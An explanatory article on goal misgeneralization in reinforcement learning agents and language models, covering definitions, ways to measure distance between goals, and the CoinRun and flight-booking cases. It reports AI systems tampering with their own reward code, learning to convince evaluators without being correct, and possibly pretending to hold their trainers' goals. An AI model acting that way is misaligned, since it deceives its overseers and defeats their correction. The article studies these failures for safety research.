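# How far proxy goals strayed in documented cases of goal misgeneralization

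## What goal misgeneralization is, and two expectations about it

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system meets conditions unlike those of its training and uses the skills it learned for something its designers did not want, even though the feedback they gave it in training was correct. Researchers have documented the problem in agents that play simple video games, in agents that move around simulated worlds and, more debatably, in language models. The term dates from 2022, but people were discussing the worry informally by 2016. They compared it to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures who care more about food and love.

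When a system learns the wrong goal, some writers on AI risk expect that goal to be close to the intended one, while others expect the two to have little in common. The same few experiments bear on both views.

### Learning from reward

Most of the documented cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as the picture on a game's screen), takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that leads from observations to actions, and in modern systems a neural network computes it. Over many attempts, or episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designers never have to tell the agent what the goal is. They write a function that calculates the reward and hope the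 resulting policy will also do the right thing in situations where the function never scored it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple set-up. The agent saw a picture of an eight-by-eight maze and could move up, down, left or right. Reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, earned a reward of +1 and ended the episode. Every other move earned −0.1, and the episode ended after 200 moves if the agent had not reached a goal. Each episode in the training environment used a new maze, so the agent could not memorize a route. Brown and Young then put the agents into test environments, which were mazes with two objects, some in colors or shapes that no agent had seen before, and recorded which object each agent went to.

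That change is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets afterwards. The shift can be ordinary, such as a moved object, a longer episode or a different partner. Many conditions also stay fixed during training without anyone deciding that they should. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned its user's habits before the COVID-19 pandemic and kept booking restaurant tables during it.

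### When the data fit more than one goal

Suppose a postal depot trains a robot arm to put fragile parcels on a padded shelf and all other parcels in a bin. The arm gains a point for each parcel it places correctly and loses one for each mistake, and the scoring is never wrong. During training, every fragile parcel has a red sticker and no sturdy parcel does. Following either rule, "shelve the fragile parcels" or "shelve the parcels with red stickers", therefore earns the same score, and training on more parcels of the same kind would not separate the two. When the depot later runs out of stickers, the arm still handles parcels as skillfully as before, but it drops a box marked GLASS into the bin.

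The arm's training was underspecified, meaning that the data fit several goals equally well. The intended goal, which the designers wanted and the reward correctly measured, was to shelve fragile parcels. Shelving stickered parcels was a proxy goal, a different goal that earned high reward in training and that the arm appears to pursue afterwards.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized the idea in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. The second goal diverges substantially from the first if, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for the second does very badly on the first. They proved that when both conditions hold, a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in training may produce one that misgeneralizes. The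 proof shows that this outcome is possible but does not establish how often it occurs.

When two goals fit the training data equally well, which one an agent learns depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to find some patterns more readily than others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expected agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or offers more frequent signs of progress. Agents can also learn a proxy when the training data distinguishes the two goals. This happened in some of the documented cases, where the proxy still earned enough reward.

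### What counts, and what does not

Langosco and colleagues start from an agent trained to maximize a reward R. It misgeneralizes if, after a distribution shift, it achieves low reward because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize some other reward R′. R corresponds to the intended goal and R′ to the proxy goal. The word "appearing" matters, since the definition concerns behavior and makes no claim about wishes inside the network. (They also proposed a formal test for whether behavior is goal-directed at all.)

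Shah and colleagues widened the definition to cover any learning system, whether or not it learns from reward, and added the condition that the system must have the capabilities the intended goal requires in the new setting. Under their definition of capability, which they call provisional, a system is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a short round of extra training, would quickly get it to do the task well. The arm at the depot probably meets this condition, because the box is still labeled GLASS and a few corrected examples might teach the arm to go by the label. But if the new parcels all came in identical gray crates, with no outward sign of their contents, no amount of tuning would help. The arm would still bin the wine glasses in an orderly way, and Shah and colleagues would attribute this to a lack of capability.

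Langosco and colleagues' definition requires "low" reward, without fixing how low, and Friedl and colleagues' definition requires the agent's policies to be "very suboptimal". A proxy goal that lost almost no reward in the new setting would hardly qualify, and few people would write a paper about it. The documented cases are therefore biased toward large losses of reward. They need not be biased toward strange goals, because a goal can be conceptually quite close to the intended one and still lose most of the reward.

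In a plain capability failure, the system does nothing coherent in the new situation. When Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. In slides for a talk on their paper, Langosco and colleagues gave the example of a game-playing agent whose view of the screen they had corrupted by changing the contrast. From the score alone, such a failure can look like goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes the two by sorting test levels according to whether the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behavior. A misgeneralizing agent should still do well where the goals agree, and should do well by the proxy where they disagree, even though nobody trained it on a proxy score.

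In specification gaming, by contrast, the feedback itself is wrong. Suppose a clerk scored the depot's arm by glancing over from across the room, and the arm learned to place parcels so that they only looked safe. It would be doing exactly what earned it points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a real case, in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Langosco and colleagues tell the two problems apart by the agent's score on the reward its designers wrote, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralization.

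In goal misgeneralization, a proxy goal is one that the system learns even though the designers' measure was correct. Writers on specification gaming also use the word "proxy", but they mean a flawed measure that the designers chose.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single system can have both problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an example. Researchers trained AI systems in environments that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and the systems then occasionally tampered with their own code to change their reward. The two problems are easy to tell apart in a video game, because a program gives the reward exactly when the agent touches the right object. When the reward comes from human judgments, someone has to establish that the judgments were right before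 they can tell the problems apart.

### Near misses or gross divergence

The near-miss expectation is that misgeneralized goals will resemble the intended ones and differ from them in limited ways. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) presents a version of it for advanced AI. Grace uses d for the distance between the goals that people train into a system and the goals it ends up with, and suggests that d is plausibly very small, so "We basically get what we trained for." Grace accepts that d could be anything if the system merely pretends to have the goals its trainers want. If the expectation is right, one should be able to describe a trained agent's goal as the intended goal with small changes, such as a missing exception or a shifted boundary. The agent should act as intended in most new situations and keep most of the reward. Its mistakes should cluster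 in a few kinds of situation, and more training data should make them rarer. The depot's arm, for example, would shelve glass and china correctly, with or without stickers, but would occasionally bin a violin.

The gross-divergence expectation is that misgeneralized goals will have little in common with the intended ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect this of powerful AI. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that such a system will steer toward something that seems "pointless and alien" to people. Another page of that material, on why an AI's goals may differ from those it was trained for, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring smooth arm movements, bright colors, or approving looks from its owner, and most likely would have a whole bundle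 of such preferences, any of which would get the barn painted. On this view, a trained agent should look fine in training and in similar conditions. Once conditions change enough, it should pursue ends that can be described without mentioning the intended goal, and the reward should collapse. People should also find those ends hard to predict. For example, the depot's arm might turn out to have been pursuing red objects all along, and so shelve a fire bucket.

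Good behavior in training therefore fits both expectations. We can distinguish the two expectations only in situations where the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behavior, which is why a few small experiments with moved coins and switched partners have drawn so much attention.

Many people put some weight on each expectation. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sorted the goals that a hypothetical AI system able to automate research engineering might acquire. One category contains unintended versions of the goals the developers wrote down or meant, which Kokotajlo describes as "sorta aligned". Another contains proxies that correlated with reward in training, along with aims that are useful for many purposes, such as gaining resources. Kokotajlo gave the first category a 70% chance of featuring prominently in the system's behavior and the second 50%. One colleague gave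 them 40% and 80%, and another gave both 50%. The figures can add up to more than 100% because one system can have several goals. The categories match the two expectations only loosely, since a proxy may be close to the intended goal or far from it.

The disagreement matters more as systems become more capable. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but as Langosco and colleagues note, an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. If the near-miss expectation holds, developers may be able to find the remaining errors by testing and shrink them with better data. Grace adds that if an AI's values differed from one's own only as much as other people's do, leaving the future to it might be no worse than leaving it to those people. If the gross-divergence expectation holds, testing in familiar conditions gives little assurance. In *Won't AIs care at least a little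 about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), grants that the concern about alien drives "has real force" but finds it less worrying for systems of intermediate capability, mainly because he thinks safety does not require long-term goals that people would be happy to see an AI optimize extremely hard.

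A proxy goal that is conceptually close to the intended one can still lead to a severe outcome. In an essay on *near miss* scenarios on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes an extreme case, an AI that represents human values perfectly except for a flipped sign, and so works to minimize them. An AI that cared only about paperclips would do far less harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that lost reward is not always harm, because an agent can fall well short of the best possible result and still leave people better off than if nobody had deployed it. They propose two other baselines, the value people would get with no agent and the typically far lower value of a course of events unrelated to people's preferences.

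### The documented cases

Langosco and colleagues built four of the main cases. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it still runs to the end when the coin is elsewhere. Another agent, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, still goes to that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. A third agent was trained to seek a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In a maze with keys and chests, an agent rewarded only for opening chests hoards keys it cannot use.

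Shah and colleagues reported the other five. An agent that needs shields against monsters keeps collecting them after the monsters are gone. A woodcutting agent cuts down trees faster than they can grow back. In a three-dimensional world, an agent that learned by following an expert partner keeps following a bad one despite repeated penalties. The language model Gopher, after seeing examples of algebra problems in which it had to ask for missing values, asks a needless question when nothing is missing. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gives advice on shoplifting. This last case may not be goal misgeneralization, because the people who rated its answers in training may have preferred such advice.

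## How to measure the distance between two goals

To say that an agent "hoards keys" is to attribute a goal to a neural network. Researchers infer that goal from the agent's behavior, because nobody wrote it down and they can't read it directly from the network. An estimate of how far a proxy goal strayed therefore can't be more reliable than that inference.

### When behavior counts as pursuing a goal

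The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their aims. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the path's curve. The mechanical account of a program that plays the board game Go well is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

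Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this observation into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system an agent if a goal explains its behavior better than a fixed rule for reacting does, and a device otherwise. Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this test and tried it on a 20-by-20 grid.

The calculation starts from a trajectory τ, an observed sequence of positions and moves. To see how well goals explain it, Langosco and colleagues listed candidate goals, one for reaching each accessible square and one for reaching the true goal wherever it was. For each candidate R, they calculated how probable the observed moves would be for an agent that usually takes a best move toward R but errs at some rate, and averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. They then averaged over the candidates, giving each the same prior weight η(R), to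 get the agent mixture, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R).

The device mixture works the same way, with reaction rules instead of goals. A device in this grid detects only the kind of square ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and has a fixed move for each kind, again with occasional errors. Averaging over all such rules gives p_dev(τ). A trajectory counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger than p_dev. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the test and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average.

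Langosco and colleagues reported the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Trajectories | As agent | As device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy heads for the old spot | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy finds it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

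For the misgeneralizing policy, the gap of 15.9 means the path is about eight million times as probable if the policy is pursuing a goal as it is if the policy is following a reaction rule. Both accounts explain the capability failure poorly, though the reaction rule explains it slightly better.

Langosco and colleagues generated these trajectories with scripts written to imitate each kind of policy, not with trained networks. The results therefore show that the test sorts clear-cut cases correctly. Nobody has run it on the video-game agents in the same paper. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard, because a sensible list of candidate goals is difficult to write and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Instead, they watched how those agents behaved and proposed a goal that would explain the behavior.

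The verdict also depends on which goals the observer considers and whether those goals can change. One of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories follows the walls of a small maze. The rule "turn right when a wall is ahead" explained it much better than the agent account did, scoring 20.1 to 45.6 (lower is better). However, the only candidate goals were four colored balloons, so the experiment did not test the goal "avoid walls". Another trajectory heads for one balloon and then turns toward a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent account scored 92.1, worse than the device account's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals midway, the agent account scored 30.3, better than the device account.

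A later proposal, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), scores a policy against one stated goal at a time. The score reflects how well one can predict the policy's behavior by assuming that it pursues that goal to some degree, so a higher score means the policy's performance on the goal is less likely to be an accident. The basic score is never negative, but a variant gives negative scores to policies that do worse than random. This would distinguish an agent that pursues the intended goal from one that systematically works against it.

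### One behavior, several goals

Even when a trajectory clearly belongs to an agent, it may not show which goal the agent has. In the trajectory with the change of course, the early moves made one balloon an unlikely target, but for a long stretch the calculation gave no way to distinguish the other three. Shah and colleagues allow for this in their definition, which counts a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if the system does well at that goal without further tuning. The same behavior may therefore be consistent with several goals.

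The robot arm at the postal depot learned to shelve parcels with red stickers when its designers wanted it to shelve fragile ones. Everything it has done fits the goal "shelve stickered parcels", but also "shelve red things" and "keep red out of the bin". The first sounds like a small departure from the intended goal, while the two about color sound much stranger. Nothing in the arm's record favors either kind of description until someone hands it a red object that isn't a parcel, such as a fire bucket.

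Anyone who reports that a proxy was close to the intended goal, or far from it, has already chosen a description of the proxy. A reasonable policy is to prefer the simplest description that predicts behavior in new situations, and to run further tests where competing descriptions disagree. This still leaves some choice, and a writer who expects near misses will tend to describe a proxy differently from one who expects gross divergence.

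### Three yardsticks

**Conceptual distance** is how much the best description of the proxy goal differs from the description of the intended goal. One estimates it by listing what the two share and what would have to change to turn one into the other. The arm's proxy keeps the shelf, the bin and the sorting, but replaces one property of the parcels with another. This measure is the most relevant to whether learned goals resemble intended ones, but it is also the least exact. One could count the symbols needed to turn one description into the other, but the count would depend on the language used. Marklund and colleagues face a similar problem when they define a course of events unrelated to human preferences as the one with the shortest program. They argue that any common programming language would work, but admit that one can construct pathological languages in which the best possible outcome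 is also the simplest to describe.

Conceptual distance also doesn't measure consequences. A goal that differs from the intended one by a single word can produce the same behavior for years or cause severe harm on the first day.

**Behavioral distance** is how often the system acts differently from one that pursues the intended goal. It is usually best to compare outcomes, such as which object the agent reached, because two agents with the same goal may take different routes. The distance can change even when the proxy goal stays the same. If the depot runs out of stickers and 10% of parcels are fragile, the arm bins the fragile ones and handles the rest correctly, so the behavioral distance is 10%. If half the parcels are fragile, it is 50%. If someone puts stickers on all the sturdy parcels and none of the fragile ones, it is 100%.

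Behavioral distance therefore depends on the situations chosen for the comparison as well as on the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* puts this in a formula. A level is distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal there and still lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. If a fraction β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and such levels were rare enough in training, then a policy can look nearly optimal in training and lose more than β × C on average in deployment. The loss depends on how often the goals conflict and how much intended reward is lost in each conflict. In most of the documented cases, researchers designed the test to make the goals conflict, which pushes β toward one, so a high behavioral distance in such a test is partly a result of its design.

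**Reward shortfall** takes account of cost. It is the intended reward that the system loses, as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one:

(best − achieved) / (best − random)

A shortfall of 0 means the system did as well as possible, 1 means it did no better than random, and anything above 1 means it did worse than random. The arm earns a point for each parcel it handles correctly and loses one for each mistake, so on 100 parcels the best score is 100, and deciding by coin toss averages 0. With 10 fragile parcels and no stickers, the arm scores 80, a shortfall of 0.2. With 50 fragile parcels and no stickers, it scores 0, a shortfall of 1. With the prankster's stickers, it scores −100, a shortfall of 2.

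In these examples the shortfall is always twice the behavioral distance, because every mistake loses the same number of points. Suppose instead that one of the 100 parcels contains a violin, has no sticker, and loses 50 points if binned. The arm bins it, handles the other 99 parcels correctly, and scores 49. Deciding by coin toss would average −24.5, so a behavioral distance of 1% produces a shortfall of 51 / 124.5, or 0.41.

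When a random policy is the reference point, a shortfall well above 1 is a sign that the system's skill is working against the intended goal, because a broken system usually does about as badly as a random one. But minor losses look enormous where random behavior does nearly as well as the best policy, since the denominator is small, and serious losses look mild where random behavior is disastrous. An alternative is to divide by the gap between the best policy and the worst. Marklund and colleagues object that the worst policy is what a capable and malicious agent would follow, whereas the usual worry is an agent that does damage as a by-product of pursuing something else.

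Judging whether the system did harm requires two baselines, which Marklund and colleagues proposed. V∅ is the performance with no agent, and V⊥ is the performance when events are unrelated to people's preferences. They call a performance V catastrophic to degree η if V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅, where η runs from 0 to 1. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below V∅, but only by a small fraction of the distance to V⊥. In their worked example, people on a grid have already improved the state of the world and continue to do so, and V∅ is about 7.8 while V⊥ is 0. Roughly 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people had already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. Most video games have no such earlier improvements for an agent to destroy. In a game that rewards only touching an object, an agent that never touches it has a shortfall of 1, or somewhat more if random play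 sometimes touches the object, but it leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed switched off.

### Distances between reward functions

Two goals can be compared more exactly if both can be written as reward functions, which assign a number to every step an agent might take. Subtracting one function from the other and adding up the differences is an unreliable way to measure the distance between them, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out. Multiplying every reward by a thousand makes the numerical difference huge without changing which behavior is best. A reward function with very small values is almost identical numerically to its negative, even though the two rank all behavior in opposite orders.

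Rewards can also differ by potential shaping. Suppose the designers add a bonus for each step toward the exit of a maze and subtract it when the agent retreats. The new reward is R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where R is the original reward, Φ measures progress, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The agent cannot gain reward by walking in circles, so the best policy stays the same. A sensible distance should therefore count the rewards with and without the bonus as the same goal.

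*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance between reward functions, called EPIC, to check those that a program had learned from human data. The usual check is to train an agent on the learned function and watch what it does, but this can mislead. In the paper's example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned function ranks A first, then C, then B. An agent trained on it goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

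EPIC first rewrites each reward function in a standard form that removes any shaping, by adjusting the reward for each step according to the average rewards available from the states it connects. It then computes the correlation ρ between the standardized functions over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent goals, 1 for opposite goals and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

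EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that don't show up in behavior. Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions, one of which included a cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, the same route is best under both functions. If the agent may slip, the best route under the cliff function moves up a row, where the agent accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27, even though someone watching the agent on the grid without slipping would see no difference.

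The measured distance depends on the coverage distribution, however. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward function they named Mirage, built for a task in which a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's moves, 0.017 on random moves, and about 0.4 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward itself. When training has gone well, the data designers have resembles the expert's moves, on which the two goals are practically indistinguishable.

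A small EPIC distance limits how much reward an agent can lose by optimizing one function instead of the other, provided that the coverage distribution includes the steps such agents would take. A large distance does not guarantee a large loss. For example, if the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies earn the same reward, so pursuing even a very different goal loses nothing. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values are unreliable.

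Skalse and colleagues developed STARC, a family of distances that takes the environment into account from the start. A STARC distance removes shaping and any differences that cannot matter given where each action leads. It then scales both reward functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Geometrically, this is the angle between two directions in the space of achievable behavior. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. They also proved that EPIC guarantees neither bound for losses measured on that scale. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with the reward actually lost was 0.778, against 0.856 for a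 comparable STARC distance.

STARC measures distance relative to an environment, so a proxy goal has no single fixed distance from the intended goal. At the old depot, where every fragile parcel had a sticker and no sturdy one did, the arm's two candidate goals agreed on every step that could occur, so their STARC distance was zero. The distance is positive at the depot without stickers, and it would be different again with the prankster's stickers.

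Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report an EPIC or STARC distance for any of their cases. One reason is that these distances are hard to estimate. When Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling in a simulated robot arm, two equivalent reward functions came out 0.90 apart. The true value was 0, and the value for exactly opposite functions was 1.71. The estimates ranked the functions in the right order, but estimating distances in an environment made of pixels would be harder still. Another reason is that a trained policy does not come with a reward function. Someone could write down "10 points for the coin" and "10 points for the right-hand end" and compute the exact distance between them, but one of the two would still be a guess about the agent's goal.

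### Booking the worst flight

One example from Shah and colleagues avoids this problem because it involves no neural network, and the learned goal is a list of three numbers that anyone can read. An assistant books flights for Alice and learns her preferences by searching for weights that explain her past choices. It scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 or 0), multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. It then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3]: she dislikes paying, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes night flights. The assistant happens to learn [1, −5, 2].

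Alice chose twice from a list of three flights, and both times she took the non-stop night flight. The table lists these flights with their scores, followed by three invented non-stop flights for a later trip.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1, chosen | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| List 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| List 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
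| List 2, chosen | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| List 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| List 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |
| New trip | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| New trip | 6 | 0 | 1 | −9 | 8 |
| New trip | 9 | 0 | 1 | −12 | 11 |

Each chosen flight has to beat two others, which makes four constraints, and both sets of weights satisfy all four. Every constraint compares a non-stop flight with a one-stop flight. These comparisons show that Alice strongly dislikes stops, but not whether she likes or dislikes paying more or flying at night. The assistant guessed wrong on both. In Shah and colleagues' own test, the learned weights pick the worst flight available. The same happens with the invented trip, where the assistant books the expensive night flight and ranks all three flights in reverse.

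The behavioral distance is zero on the training lists and 100% on the new trip. A random choice among the three new flights would average −8.33, so the shortfall is (−4 + 12) / (−4 + 8.33), or about 1.85.

Conceptual distance is harder to measure, even when the weights are known. The learned goal has the most important preference exactly right and the other two backwards. Lists of weights are often compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying the weights pairwise and adding gives −1 + 25 − 6 = 18. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists, √35 and √30, gives a cosine of about 0.56. That looks like a fair resemblance and would fit the expectation of a near miss.

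If the costs are restated in thousands of dollars instead of hundreds, the cost weights become −10 and 10 and every flight keeps its score, but the cosine drops to −0.62. Among non-stop flights, only cost and night matter, and the cosine computed from those two weights alone, in the original units, is −0.99.

Correlating the scores of actual flights, as in the last step of EPIC, makes the distance independent of units. The correlation is 0.80 over the six flights in Alice's past lists, which gives a distance of 0.31. Over the three new flights it is −0.998, which gives a distance of almost exactly 1. One more past choice, in which Alice took a cheap daytime non-stop flight over an expensive night one, would have ruled out the learned weights but not [0.5, −5, −4], which fits all of her choices and would make the assistant book the most expensive daytime flight it could find.

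## CoinRun: a direction in place of the coin

A CoinRun agent is a neural network that turns a small picture of a video game into a button press. Unlike the flight assistant, it has no readable list of weights, so researchers have had to change the game to work out its goal.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simpler relative of platform games such as Sonic, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a number, so there are always new levels available. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with deadly buzzsaws, monsters and lava pits in between. The agent gets a reward only for taking the coin. A level ends when the character takes the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 steps.

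Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was at a random spot the character could reach. The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment at DeepMind, published videos in which the agent reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, earning zero reward.

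### The coin, the wall or the right

Running to the end of the level is consistent with at least two proxy goals, reaching the wall there and moving right. Langosco and colleagues used the agent's actor-critic design to find out which one it had learned. A shared part of the network processes the picture and feeds two outputs, an actor that gives a probability for each button and a critic that forecasts the reward still to come as a single number. During training, the algorithm makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic forecast. The actor therefore learns from the critic, but the critic has no part in choosing moves once training is over.

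Langosco and colleagues first compared the critic's forecasts on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped how much a small change in each pixel would alter the forecast. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they warn that such maps are hard to read and that the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

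Critics can learn finer distinctions than this one did. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) applied a similar test to an agent in the survival game Crafter, changing one part of the observation at a time, and found that its critic had learned that a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the wall were equally good signs of success, so training did not require the critic to tell them apart.

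The second test used a wall that the character could walk through. If the actor had been heading for the place the critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it and kept going right every time. In one typical episode, the critic's forecast peaked at about step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall.

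Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which was beside the wall in every training level, so the critic learned to forecast reward from the wall. The actor learned from those forecasts to move right, because doing so raised them. When the coin is moved, the wall no longer predicts reward, and when the wall is opened, moving right no longer always raises the forecast. Training could not have taught the agent to stop at the wall, because the level always ended there.

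Because of this split, inspecting an agent's critic may not reveal the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could go wrong even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. A critic also only forecasts reward, so high values near the wall show that the wall predicted reward, but do not by themselves show that the agent was trying to get there. The actor's behavior is better evidence, and it suggests a goal of "move right", though the agent also avoids hazards on the way.

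### Whether the coin had any pull

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so collecting the coin doesn't prove that the agent was pursuing it. The two main studies checked for this and got slightly different results.

Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin. This suggests that it had only been running into coins on its way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their own agent, trained with the coin always at the end, missed the coin and ran to the end somewhat less often than this. Taken at face value, the difference means the agent was weakly drawn to the coin.

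Both results may be right, since the agents differed. DeepMind's agent had a memory and learned with a different algorithm. The measures also differed. Langosco and colleagues counted a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end. An agent that dies halfway misses the coin without adding to that count, so deaths could push the rate below the baseline, unless the baseline also allowed for them. Shah and colleagues compared the same agents' rewards with and without a visible coin. This is a cleaner test because deaths lower both scores, but it could still have missed a very small effect. They averaged over ten agents playing 1,000 episodes each, a sample in which chance alone produces differences of around 0.7 percentage points in how often the agents get the coin.

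A third measurement comes from Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), whose paper *CoinRun* presented the company Aligned AI's own method for fixing the problem. They trained a standard agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down.

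With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is too large to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that all of it comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. The comparison can't show whether this is right, because a program that jumps at random will run into coins at a different rate from a skilled agent that can't see them. Their recordings are stronger evidence. In one, the agent repeatedly jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind it.

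Another approach is to look inside the network for features that respond to the coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent they had trained on ordinary CoinRun levels for about two billion steps. In the third of its five image-processing layers, they found a feature that responds to coins and usually raises the critic's forecast of the chance of success. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated this feature, and the forecast jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step.

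That network could detect coins, and its critic used them in its forecasts. It is hard to determine how much, because coins and long walls appeared together at the end of every level. In a toy example from Hilton and colleagues, the forecast should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The forecasts in training would be about the same, but a coin alone in the middle of a level would have three times the effect in the second case. The critic's training was therefore underspecified in the same way as the agent's.

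Seeing the coin did not lead to pursuing it. On levels with moved coins, this same network also runs past the coin to the end unless it happens to bump into it. (Those levels come from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.)

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found less evidence that the agent responded to the coin. They trained a new agent with the coin at the end of each level, then tested it in levels where the coin had been moved. An expert agent took over whenever the first agent's action probabilities showed that it was unsure. The expert took over most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely near the actual coin, so the first agent usually became unsure only after it had already gone wrong.

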